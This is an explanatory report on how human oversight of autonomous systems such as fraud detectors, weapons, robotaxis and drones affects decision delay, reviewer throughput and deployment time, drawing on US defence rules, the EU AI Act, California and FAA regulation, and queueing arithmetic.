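# Whether human oversight slows down autonomous decision systems

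## Where supervision enters a machine's decision

Human oversight of autonomous decision systems means people supervising machines that can choose and carry out actions without a new instruction for each one. Such systems steer cars, pick out military targets, trade shares and rewrite software. Laws, contracts and company rules often require that people be able to check the machine's decisions, stop them or answer for them. This is meant to catch mistakes and keep someone responsible. It also takes time, because people read and judge far more slowly than computers calculate. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), 2025) cites a warning by Crootof and colleagues that combining people with machines can produce the worst of both, where "human slowness roadblocks algorithmic speed".

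How much time oversight costs depends heavily on where in the decision the person stands.

### Four places in one decision

A bank's fraud detection program, for example, might check a card payment from a shop abroad. It gathers the details (the amount, the place, and the customer's recent purchases), estimates how likely it is that a thief has the card, decides whether to freeze it, and carries out the decision. People at the bank can supervise the freeze at four points.

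People can supervise the program before any payment comes in by writing down the conditions under which it may act alone. For example, they may let it freeze only private customers' cards, for at most 24 hours, and no more than 500 a day. These advance limits add almost no time to a single freeze, since the program only has to compare its choice with a list.

Under prior approval, the program decides to freeze a card, puts the case on a clerk's screen and waits. The card stays live unless the clerk approves the freeze. With a veto window, the program announces the freeze, waits two minutes and then goes ahead unless the clerk has objected. Under after-the-fact review, the card freezes at once and the clerk looks at the case that afternoon. She can lift the freeze and ask for a change to the program's settings, but it is too late to spare the customer embarrassment at the till. The EDPS treats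 the stage just before a decision takes effect as potentially the most consequential one for oversight, because a person can still prevent the harm. Only prior approval and a veto window let the clerk judge this freeze beforehand, and both delay it.

Designers choose what a system does when nobody answers. *Plan or not* (2014) tested a search-and-rescue robot that beeped after each action and gave its human partner ten seconds to respond. If the partner didn't respond, one version of the robot carried on with its own plan and the other kept waiting. Todoist, a task-list app, has a third design, described in its help page *Add Human in the Loop to your automation*. An automation that asks its user a question stops altogether if no answer comes within the response window, which is one week by default. So if the bank's clerk is at lunch, requiring prior approval leads to a late freeze or none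 at all, while a veto window leads to a freeze that nobody has checked.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most writing on the subject uses a different vocabulary, in which people are "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The loop comes from control engineering. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces the image to a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, in which a sensor measures something, a controller determines a response, an actuator carries it out, and the effect returns to the sensor. A person placed on that circuit is literally in the loop. The phrase has since acquired other meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) distinguishes three origins: aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses also serve as training material.

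*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes three kinds of supervision for software agents, programs that work through many-step tasks on a computer by themselves, and its labels roughly match current use. A human in the loop approves every consequential action before it runs. A human on the loop watches alerts or a dashboard and steps in for exceptions. With the human out of the loop, the agent acts alone with occasional guidance. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), approval suits separate actions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, while the on-the-loop role suits situations in which human decisions may come too late.

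These labels are too loose to show whether oversight slows a system down, though. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) counts spam filters and fraud detectors as "on the loop" if people can override the result afterwards. By that test, the bank's program is on the loop whether the clerk reviews freezes in the afternoon or has two minutes to veto each one beforehand, but only the veto delays the freezes. *Humanwashing* fairly objects that describing a person as in, on or next to the loop tells a reader little about what control that person has.

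Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test based on what would happen without the person. Someone is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux call the first role a gate and the second a switch. A compulsory sign-off is a gate however routine it has become, because no decision takes effect without it.

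Baum and Laux then divide the switch role by time, into three modes that closely match three of the bank's arrangements. Synchronous oversight, in which a person can intervene before the decision takes effect, covers the veto window. Asynchronous oversight, which affects later decisions, covers after-the-fact review. Anticipatory oversight, which sets boundaries beforehand and revises them with experience, covers advance limits. A delay does not change the category. If a bank held all its decisions overnight and released them after a morning check, Baum and Laux would still call the arrangement synchronous, "with latency".

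One person can hold several of these roles in the same machine. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change (a gate) and picks its own route unless the driver overrides it (a switch). In an emergency it brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, although the driver may have adjusted the braking thresholds beforehand. Whether a human is in the loop is therefore a separate question for the lane change, the route and the braking, rather than one question about the whole car.

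Gates and switches affect decision time differently. A gate delays a decision for as long as the person takes, with no upper bound. A veto window is a switch that delays every decision by its full length, even if nobody ever objects. Live monitoring with a stop button is also a switch, but it adds no delay until someone presses the button. A gate can also delay a decision without adding any scrutiny. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses the same taxonomy to argue that a gate people pass as a matter of routine supplies no oversight at all.

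### Scales of automation

Engineers had a more detailed scale than the loop labels long before software agents existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels of automation, from a person doing nearly everything to a computer doing nearly everything. Most later writers use the 2000 revision by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. The table follows the list in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), with the bank's card freeze added at each level.

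| Level | What the computer does | The card freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A clerk reads the payment records and freezes the card by hand |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | The screen lists every response: allow, refuse, phone the customer, freeze |
| 3 | Cuts the options to a few | The screen shows two: refuse or freeze |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends a freeze, and the clerk carries it out |
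| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The clerk clicks "yes" and the program freezes the card |
| 6 | Leaves a limited time for a veto, then acts | The program freezes the card after two minutes unless the clerk objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The program freezes the card and sends the clerk a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | The freeze sits in a log that the clerk can consult |
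| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own rules call for it | The clerk hears only of freezes that the program classes as unusual |
| 10 | Acts with no regard to the person | The program freezes the card and no clerk has any part in it |

Prior approval is level 5 and the veto window is level 6. Baum and Laux point out that the scale does not mark the break between these two levels, though it is the most important one, because at level 6 the freeze no longer needs the clerk's approval and the clerk can only prevent it.

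From level 7 upwards, the program carries out the freeze without waiting for anyone. These levels differ in what the clerk finds out afterwards, which determines whether review after the fact can work. Review is awkward at level 9 because it depends on the program's ability to pick out its own doubtful cases, and the EDPS warns that automated systems are often poorly equipped to assess the limits of their own capabilities. The scale describes how a person and a computer share a decision and leaves out limits set in advance, so a bank could cap the program at 500 freezes a day whether it runs at level 5 or level 10.

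The 2000 paper added a second dimension by splitting the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. Each function can have its own level of automation. The bank might fully automate the gathering of payment details and the fraud score, keep the choice to freeze at level 5, and let the program carry out the freeze in milliseconds once the clerk has clicked. Every step is then fast except the choice to freeze, and the dispute about oversight and speed is largely about that step.

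### Three ways to be slow

"Oversight slows the system down" can mean three things. Decision delay is the time supervision adds to one decision. The throughput ceiling is the largest number of decisions per hour that the supervisors can handle. Deployment delay is the time reviews and permits add before anyone may use the system.

Suppose the bank requires prior approval and a clerk needs 30 seconds for each case. Every freeze then comes at least 30 seconds late, and one clerk can clear at most 120 an hour. If the program proposes only 20 an hour, the ceiling hardly matters, but the 30 seconds remain. Hiring nine more clerks lifts the ceiling to 1,200 an hour and takes nothing off the 30 seconds. (When proposals come close to the ceiling they start to queue, and the delay grows well past 30 seconds; the same arithmetic limits how many machines one person can supervise.)

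In other arrangements, supervision imposes only a delay or only a ceiling on the number of decisions. A two-minute veto window delays every freeze but does not cap their number, because a thousand windows can run at once, although the clerks will look at only some of the cases. If freezes instead take effect immediately but a clerk must review each one the same day, the rule delays no freezes but limits how many the program can make. At five minutes per review and seven working hours, one clerk can review 84 cases a day, so the bank must hold the program to that number, hire more clerks, or break its own rule.

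Oversight can delay a system's deployment without slowing its decisions afterward. The bank's lawyers, auditors and regulator might spend nine months on the program before deployment and then let it run unsupervised at full speed. Conversely, a Todoist user can set up an automation in an afternoon and then leave one of its requests for input unanswered for most of a week.

### The slowdown argument

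Critics who object to supervision on grounds of speed argue that one human step holds up an otherwise fast machine. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, applies this argument to the military cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Computers can shrink the first two steps to almost nothing, but not the time a person takes to decide. As long as a person makes the decision, the whole cycle runs at human speed.

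If the machine's steps take *m* seconds and the person's step takes *h*, the decision takes *m* + *h*. Making the machine *k* times faster cuts the total to *m*/*k* + *h*, which is always more than *h*. Suppose the bank's program takes 2 seconds and the clerk takes 30, so a freeze takes 32 seconds. A program a hundred times faster would cut that to 30.02 seconds, a reduction of about 6 per cent. Without the clerk, the time would fall from 2 seconds to 0.02. The supervised bank would go from 16 times slower than the unsupervised one to about 1,500 times slower, although its clerk works as fast as before.

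That widening ratio strengthens the argument wherever someone else is racing to act first, such as a thief emptying an account, a rival trader, or an enemy who no longer requires approval. A Financial Times column, which The Straits Times carried as *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, observes that AI agents also multiply the work that people still have to direct and review, so faster machines strain the limit on how much people can review as well as making the delay matter more.

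The obvious way to reduce the delay is to have the person review faster, but the Cipher Brief piece argues that this runs into a dilemma. A reviewer who independently redoes the machine's work gives up much of the benefit of having the machine, while one who doesn't gives up much of the benefit of having a reviewer. As the piece grants, though, a quick look can catch gross errors that a computer makes and a person would not, so the dilemma is overstated. But a quick look still takes seconds and is a weaker check than the oversight requirement seemed to promise. The piece also wants people to make most decisions, and regards their slowness as a serious handicap only in particular kinds of contest.

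The argument that human oversight slows down these systems assumes that each decision must wait for a check and that a person must do the checking. One reply to the first assumption is that people can set limits on place, time, target or size in advance, and the machine can then act within them without waiting for anyone. A reply to the second is that an automated supervisor, a separate program that checks another machine's actions and blocks or escalates them, can work at machine speed. One practitioner in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) already expects AI to take over much of the routine assurance work.

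## How supervision duties grow with machine autonomy

The argument that oversight slows autonomous systems is stronger if rules tighten as machines become more independent, because each gain in autonomy would then add delay. Existing rules only partly follow this pattern. American weapons policy requires an extra review for machines that choose their own targets, but exempts some of the fastest of them. European law regulates systems mainly by their purpose, and California licenses driverless cars in stages.

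### Weapons that choose their own targets

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is the closest thing to a rule based on autonomy. It sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find and track candidates, time the shot and guide the missile to its target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It still counts as autonomous even if an operator can watch it and break off an attack.

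Many duties are the same for both classes. Developers must test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The controls must show trained operators what the weapon is doing and let them switch its functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, notes that the testing rules largely match what the department already required of weapons in general. Both classes must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target.

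An autonomous weapon must pass two additional senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding (being made available for operational use). Three high officials must approve the weapon each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

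Before development, the officials examine the weapon's design and plans. They check, for example, that it will complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask the operator for more input. They also want a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look for evidence that operators can use the controls properly, that programmers can quickly correct unwanted behaviour, and that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings and use. An approval covers only what the officials saw, so the weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside it.

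Laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments need neither review, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz explained to Breaking Defense (2023). A team can therefore build and try out an autonomous weapon before the first review can delay it.

### The exemption for fast defences

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior reviews, along with autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. It also exempts two groups of autonomous defences, provided that an operator supervises them and they attack equipment rather than people. One group protects bases and crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft against attacks that are urgent or too numerous to handle one at a time. The other protects deployed vehicles and vessels that are remotely piloted or autonomous. Shipboard guns that shoot down incoming missiles are a familiar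 example of these exempt defences.

These defences still go through testing and ordinary acquisition approval, but their exemption conflicts with the idea that duties simply rise with autonomy. A gun that picks out and destroys a missile in seconds is an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition, yet it needs less review than a slow drone that searches for parked tanks. The drafters probably reasoned that waiting would defeat the purpose of such a defence, and that its task is narrow and its targets are not people.

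The exemption from senior review has also grown to cover more kinds of autonomous weapon. For supervised defences, the Department of Defense's 2012 version covered only fixed protection of manned installations and onboard protection of manned platforms. The 2023 version adds the defence of uncrewed vehicles and networked defences, whose weapons may be some distance from the base they protect.

The reviews seem to have delayed very little in their early years. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. That rules out a direct delay up to then, though designers may have kept a person in charge of target selection partly to avoid the review. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, so the department can drop this form of oversight when speed matters most. Human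 Rights Watch regards the waiver as a loophole.

### A bill that would add checks during use

Directive 3000.09 concentrates on what happens before a weapon enters service. The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (H.R. 9729), a U.S. House bill, would add duties each time the armed forces use one. Representative Don Beyer introduced it with colleagues from both parties in July 2026. The Pentagon would have to identify the person responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force that involves an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled system. For intentionally lethal uses, it would have to ensure "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". For five years, a commander or operator would also have to check any target against a second source not generated exclusively by AI.

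Because the second duty contains the word "or", live monitoring might satisfy it without prior approval. Eric Wesley, a retired American general, and Aaron Poynton, an executive in the AI and defence business, welcome that flexibility in Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*. They fear that rigidly requiring last-moment approval would lead to deaths, and they want the law to recognise decisions that commanders make earlier.

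The second-source check looks stricter because it applies to "any target". The bill does not specify when verification must happen, so the check's effect on speed could be large or negligible. An autonomous weapon that had to wait for an operator to verify each target before the attack would work much like a semi-autonomous one. If the operator could instead verify a group of targets before launch, the check would add almost no time to each attack.

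The bill's duties do not depend on a system's autonomy either. The bill covers "artificial intelligence-enabled" systems without defining them, and a program that only recommends targets to an officer seems to qualify. It exempts missile defences and other systems that intercept weapons used against the United States or its forces. Wesley and Poynton take this exemption as recognition that some threats move too quickly for anyone to approve every shot. Unlike the directive's exemption for defences, the bill's exemption does not require an operator to supervise.

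H.R. 9729 would also require the Pentagon to report, within a year of enactment, how far the new rules had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. The report would need careful reading because the Pentagon would be assessing rules that constrain it, and a count of delayed attacks would not show how many delays prevented a mistake.

### Where the American rules stand

Both the directive and the bill are unsettled. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. In mid-September, Military Times still described the 2023 directive as the source of the requirement for human judgment.

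Congress may limit how far any update can go. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write the existing review process into law. It would also require ways to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, records of how a system selected its targets, and a central store of data on failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to confirm that weapons work as expected, although the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. More testing with far fewer resources could delay deployment further, even if the approval rules stayed the same.

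The House committee's version would instead extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would apply duties designed for autonomous weapons to planning software that only advises people.

Negotiators were still working on a final defence bill in November 2026, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. H.R. 9729 went to the House Armed Services Committee when it was introduced. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026), though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

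### Europe's rule for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 excludes military systems and regulates civil ones mainly by risk. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for choosing job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and controlling safety parts in certain products. A program that ranks applicants for a recruiter can be high-risk even though the recruiter makes every decision, while one that runs a warehouse's heating by itself may not be.

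Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system safely. These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, so autonomy affects how much oversight a high-risk system needs. Whether Article 14 applies at all depends largely on the system's purpose.

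In most cases the article requires that people be able to intervene, which need not delay anything. A recruiter could review every ranking before acting on it, or could watch for problems while the program sends out invitations. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of missing people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, which makes this requirement a gate in Baum and Laux's terms.

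Requiring two people to check each match can halve the maximum number of matches a team can clear, even if it adds no delay to each decision. If each person needs 30 seconds and both check at the same time, the decision still takes about 30 seconds but uses a full minute of staff time, so ten reviewers can clear 600 matches an hour instead of 1,200. If the second person waits for the first, the delay doubles as well.

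The legislators evidently anticipated that the double check could slow decisions. The Act's preamble says that it should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it may be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. The rule also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can seriously harm someone, so the exception removes the double check from some of the cases that seem to need it most.

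None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems that the Act lists by use, and in August 2027 for AI in products already subject to safety laws. An amending law has moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). So there is no record yet of how much Article 14 slows anything down in practice.

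### Driverless cars in California

California comes closer to having one duty per step. A robotaxi company needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the cars, and from the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the passenger service. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The commission also separates pilot programmes from deployment, and services with a driver from those without.

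A safety driver watches the road and can take the wheel at once. Without one, nobody has to watch every turn through the windscreen, but the company has more to prepare and document. Under the DMV's 2018 rules, a company that wanted to test an empty car needed a communication link to a remote operator, a training programme for those operators and a plan to help police and fire crews deal with the vehicle. To carry the public in driverless deployment, it also has to give the commission a map of its approved operating area and maintain a Passenger Safety Plan.

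It also has to report when its cars get stuck. The commission counts a "stoppage event" when a car stands still for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. California is unusual because these reports record at least some of the time that machines spend waiting for people. They omit shorter waits, such as when a car stands at a junction for 90 seconds until a remote worker answers. They may also include stops in which the help was unnecessary. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, points out in a filing to the commission that only an expert review of each case could establish whether the car needed help.

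A dispute in the same proceeding concerns services that expand. A new entrant must attest that its cars have had 30 days of experience on California roads before they carry passengers. In January 2026 the commission asked whether a company should submit a new attestation when it changes its operating area, or the types of road within it, in ways that materially affect its safety plan, such as by moving onto freeways, or whether the existing duty to update the plan is enough.

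Waymo objected to the new attestation, arguing that the commission had introduced the requirement so that new fleets would gain local experience, which established operators already have. This argument is reasonable for adding another suburb with similar streets, but weaker for freeways, because years of driving at city speeds are less useful for predicting how the cars will behave there. Directive 3000.09 is stricter for weapons, since a substantially different environment can require a new senior review even when the weapon is no more autonomous than before.

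A less autonomous car can require duties that a fully driverless one doesn't. In the same filing, Waymo asks for tighter rules on services that use driver assistance, in which a human driver must watch the road continuously. It wants those companies to obtain passengers' consent and to stop calling their services "driverless" or "robotaxi". Waymo competes with these services, so it has an interest in how they are regulated. But the request still makes sense, because a passenger who thinks the car drives itself may not notice that the driver has stopped watching.

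### A proposal to drop the pilot

The clearest attempt to reduce live supervision as autonomy grows concerns drones. Under the general American rules for small commercial drones, a certified pilot or an observer has to keep the aircraft in sight, and one pilot may fly only one drone at a time. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed new rules in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. Companies would no longer need an individual waiver for each operation in which a drone flies out of sight, and the people overseeing the flights would not need a pilot's certificate.

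Software would do most of the flying. Each company would appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for the whole service, and flight coordinators, who would oversee flights and step in when necessary. A parcel delivery firm with the simpler of two kinds of approval could have up to 100 active aircraft. In exchange, manufacturers would have to declare that their designs met accepted standards, and operators would have to keep records and report malfunctions.

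The FAA proposed to stop requiring a person's continuous attention on each flight and to rely more on the aircraft's design and the company's organisation. It treated high automation as a reason to ask less of the individual operator. The proposal itself changed nobody's duties, and a final rule can differ from it.

### How long the reviews take

Deployment delay is hard to measure because Directive 3000.09 sets no deadline for either senior review, and there appears to be no published figure for how long one takes. The statement that no weapon had needed a review by 2019 covers only how often reviews were needed, so it can't be used to estimate the wait.

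A memorandum on counter-drone equipment, which Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed on 28 September 2026, offers some indirect evidence (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). In its announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the Pentagon promised to cut the time for authorising tested systems from "months to days or weeks". Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the necessary information. If an authority has not acted within 30 days, the applicant must notify Hegseth's office. The department issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

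Those numbers are targets, and "months" is a loose description of the past rather than a measurement. They also concern permission to operate, radio frequencies, weapons safety and legality, which are all separate from the senior review for autonomous weapons. A jammer that a soldier aims by hand may need several of these approvals too. Much of the wait for a new weapon may therefore have little to do with its autonomy, and abolishing the senior review would not shorten that part.

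The memorandum includes practical ways to shorten a review without dropping it. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials can grant temporary approval when tests point to low or manageable risk. Commanders must also weigh the danger of waiting against the danger of using the equipment, which is sensible when hostile drones are already overhead.

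In December 2022, Waymo asked the California commission for permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. It received permission about eight months later, in August 2023. Its request to expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula took about six weeks, from January to March 2024. Local authorities opposed both requests, so both periods include time spent on political disputes as well as on safety review. Two cases are too few for an average, but they suggest that expanding an established service can take much less time to approve than the original service. A new 30-day attestation could narrow that gap.

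### Do duties multiply or move?

The table sets out what triggers each duty and which kind of delay it is likely to cause.

| Rule | Trigger | Duty | Likely slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, general duties | Any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it covers | Testing, clear controls, operator training | Deployment delay |
| Directive 3000.09, senior review | A weapon that selects its own targets, unless exempt | Approval before development and before fielding | Further deployment delay |
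| Directive 3000.09, exempt defences | Supervised defence against attacks on equipment or bases | Testing and an operator able to stop the weapon | Deployment delay from testing; little or no decision delay |
| H.R. 9729 (bill) | Use of force with autonomous or AI-enabled systems | A responsible person; a second-source check of targets for five years | Possibly decision delay and a throughput ceiling |
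| EU AI Act, Article 14 (not yet in application) | High-risk use | Design that lets people monitor, override and stop the system | Deployment delay; decision delay only if the user adds a wait |
| EU AI Act, biometric check (not yet in application) | Remote identification of a person | Confirmation by two people, with exceptions | Decision delay and a lower throughput ceiling |
| California's driverless-car rules | Carrying passengers without a driver | Permits, safety plan, road experience, stoppage reports | Deployment delay |
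| FAA drone proposal | Flight beyond the operator's sight | Company approval, accepted design, trained staff, records | Deployment delay, in place of constant watching by a pilot |

The most autonomous machines usually come with more formal supervision duties. A weapon that selects its own targets needs two reviews that a semi-autonomous one does not, and a driverless robotaxi needs plans and remote staff that a car with a safety driver does not. But the most demanding daily duty disappears in both cases, because an operator no longer has to select each target and nobody has to keep their hands near the wheel. Supervision shifts towards design, testing, staffing and records, and most of the time it takes is spent before deployment instead of on individual decisions.

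The two provisions in the table that resist this shift are the double check on biometric matches and H.R. 9729's check on targets. Both put people back into individual decisions because a mistaken identification could do grave harm, and both would apply to a system that only makes recommendations. (The American market-access rule for share trading also requires a check on every order, but software carries it out.)

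Some delays remain even when people no longer supervise each decision. A driverless car may still stop and request confirmation from a remote worker, and the wait then depends on how many other cars are sending requests at once. Waymo's staff usually answered these requests promptly, but during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent far more than usual and some were left standing at dark traffic lights.

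## How review capacity turns into waiting time

The power cut in San Francisco overwhelmed Waymo's staff with requests, but a queue can also form on an ordinary day, when staff have time to spare. Its length depends on utilisation, the share of a supervisor's time that requests take up. As utilisation approaches 100 per cent, waiting time grows much faster than the workload.

### One reviewer

At 30 seconds a case, the bank's clerk can review at most 120 card freezes an hour. If 96 requests an hour arrived at perfectly even intervals and each review took exactly 30 seconds, she would finish every case before the next one arrived. But real requests arrive irregularly. Four may come within a minute, so some have to wait, and then none may come for several minutes, which she can't use to work ahead.

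Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for this situation. It assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times follow an exponential distribution. This means that most reviews are short, a few are long, and the time the clerk has already spent on a case does not help predict how much longer she will need. Let *c* be the number of cases she can clear per hour, *a* the number that arrive per hour, and *W* the mean time from request to decision, including the review.

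A new request finds *N* cases ahead of it on average, counting the one on the clerk's screen. She needs 1/*c* of an hour for each of them and another 1/*c* for the new case, so *W* = (*N* + 1)/*c*. By a rule called Little's law, *N* also equals *a* × *W*: if 96 requests arrive in an hour and each stays for a twenty-fourth of an hour, four are present on average. Putting *aW* in place of *N* and solving for *W* gives

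*W* = 1/(*c* − *a*).

At 96 cases an hour, the mean delay is 1/24 of an hour, or 150 seconds, of which the review takes 30. Increasing the load by 19 per cent, to 114 cases an hour, quadruples the mean delay to 600 seconds. At 120 cases an hour or more, the delay has no stable average because the queue keeps growing for as long as the load lasts. If 130 requests an hour arrive throughout an eight-hour shift, about 80 cases are left at the end, and the last of them must wait another 40 minutes for a decision.

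If the clerk takes cases in order, about one request in twenty takes more than three times the average. At 96 cases an hour, that means more than seven and a half minutes, which is plenty of time for a thief to use the card.

With a veto window, the same congestion causes missed checks instead of longer delays. Suppose the bank uses its two-minute window and the clerk reviews all 96 cases an hour in order, including those whose window has closed. About 45 per cent of the freezes will take effect before she has finished reviewing them, rising to about 82 per cent at 114 cases an hour.

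The formula also assumes that the clerk works at the same pace however long the queue gets. A real clerk may hurry when the queue is long, which shortens the wait but weakens the check. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this trade-off for software agents but does not test it on people.

### More independent machines can mean longer waits

As machines improve and need less help, the delay may shrink, depending on how many more machines the operator then puts into service.

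Suppose one reviewer can handle 120 cases an hour and oversees 20 machines, each of which sends four requests an hour. She receives 80 requests an hour, and the mean delay is 1/40 of an hour, or 90 seconds. The machines then improve until each sends only one request an hour, and the company expands the fleet to 100. She now receives 100 requests an hour, and the mean delay doubles to 1/20 of an hour, or 180 seconds, even though each machine requests review a quarter as often. To keep the delay at 90 seconds, the 100 machines would have to send no more than 0.8 requests an hour each.

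The company may still be happy with this result. Each original machine spent about six minutes of every hour waiting (four waits of 90 seconds), while each new one spends three, and the fleet does much more work per reviewer. The longer delay matters when a single decision is urgent, but much less when the company cares only about total output.

The remaining requests may also be harder, since better machines will presumably handle the easy cases. If the average review lengthens from 30 to 35 seconds, the reviewer's capacity falls to just under 103 cases an hour. With 100 requests still arriving each hour, the mean delay rises from three minutes to 21, because the extra five seconds per review use up most of the spare capacity that kept the queue short. The same increase would hardly affect delays for a reviewer with more time to spare.

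### Sharing one queue

Cases wait much less when reviewers share a queue than when each reviewer has their own. If two clerks have separate queues and each receives 96 cases an hour, the mean delay is 150 seconds. If they share a single queue that receives 192 cases an hour, the mean delay falls to 83 seconds, because neither clerk sits idle while a case is waiting for the other.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing software agents, uses the standard formula for this arrangement. The mean wait before a review starts is the probability that a new request has to wait, divided by the team's total capacity minus the rate at which requests arrive. The probability comes from Erlang C, a calculation call centres use to plan their staffing. The table applies the formula to reviewers who each take 30 seconds a case.

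| Utilisation | Requests per reviewer per hour | Mean delay, one reviewer | Mean delay, ten reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 80% | 96 | 150 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 90% | 108 | 300 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 95% | 114 | 600 seconds | 80 seconds |

Pooling reviewers shortens the queue but not the review itself, and it requires reviewers who can handle each other's cases. If only one of the ten understands payments from abroad, those payments must all wait for that reviewer.

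*SARC* connects this arithmetic to Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Effective oversight implies that someone is available when a request arrives, so a company should decide how many reviewers to employ when it decides which actions need approval. The framework compares the expected wait with the time during which an action can still be undone without growing costs. If the wait is longer, oversight is too slow to work, even though a reviewer is formally assigned.

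### Requests that arrive together

Staffing formulas of this kind assume that requests arrive independently. Ten reviewers can clear 1,200 cases an hour, so 100 requests would use only about 8 per cent of their hourly capacity. But if all 100 arrive in the same second, the reviewers need ten rounds of 30 seconds. The average request then takes 165 seconds and the last takes five minutes. With 1,000 simultaneous requests, the last takes 50 minutes, although the team still has enough capacity for the hour.

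*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) studies this problem for centres that help driverless cars remotely. It considers a method in which a car approaching an uncertain situation sends details of it ahead. Software simulates many ways the situation might develop, and remote operators choose a response to each one before the car arrives. A single car can therefore produce hundreds of requests at once. The paper calculates how many operators a centre would need to keep the chance that all of them are busy to one in a thousand.

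The number of operators needed depends on whether the extra work comes from more cars or from more requests per car. Separate cars usually need help at different times, so their demands partly even out. In the calculations, Los Angeles has about 2.1 times the annual mileage of Minneapolis but needs only about 1.8 times as many operators. Requests from the same car arrive together and don't even out, so doubling the number of simulated scenarios doubles the staff required. A manager who treats a batch of 500 requests as 500 separate arrivals will hire too few people.

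Daw and colleagues still favour remote centres over a safety driver in every car. In their model, a taxi fleet of 1,000 needs no more operators than cars, even with batches of 500, and the advantage grows with fleet size. The result relies on test data from 2018 and an assumed average of one minute per scenario, so it is better evidence about how staffing scales than about how many people a robotaxi company should hire today.

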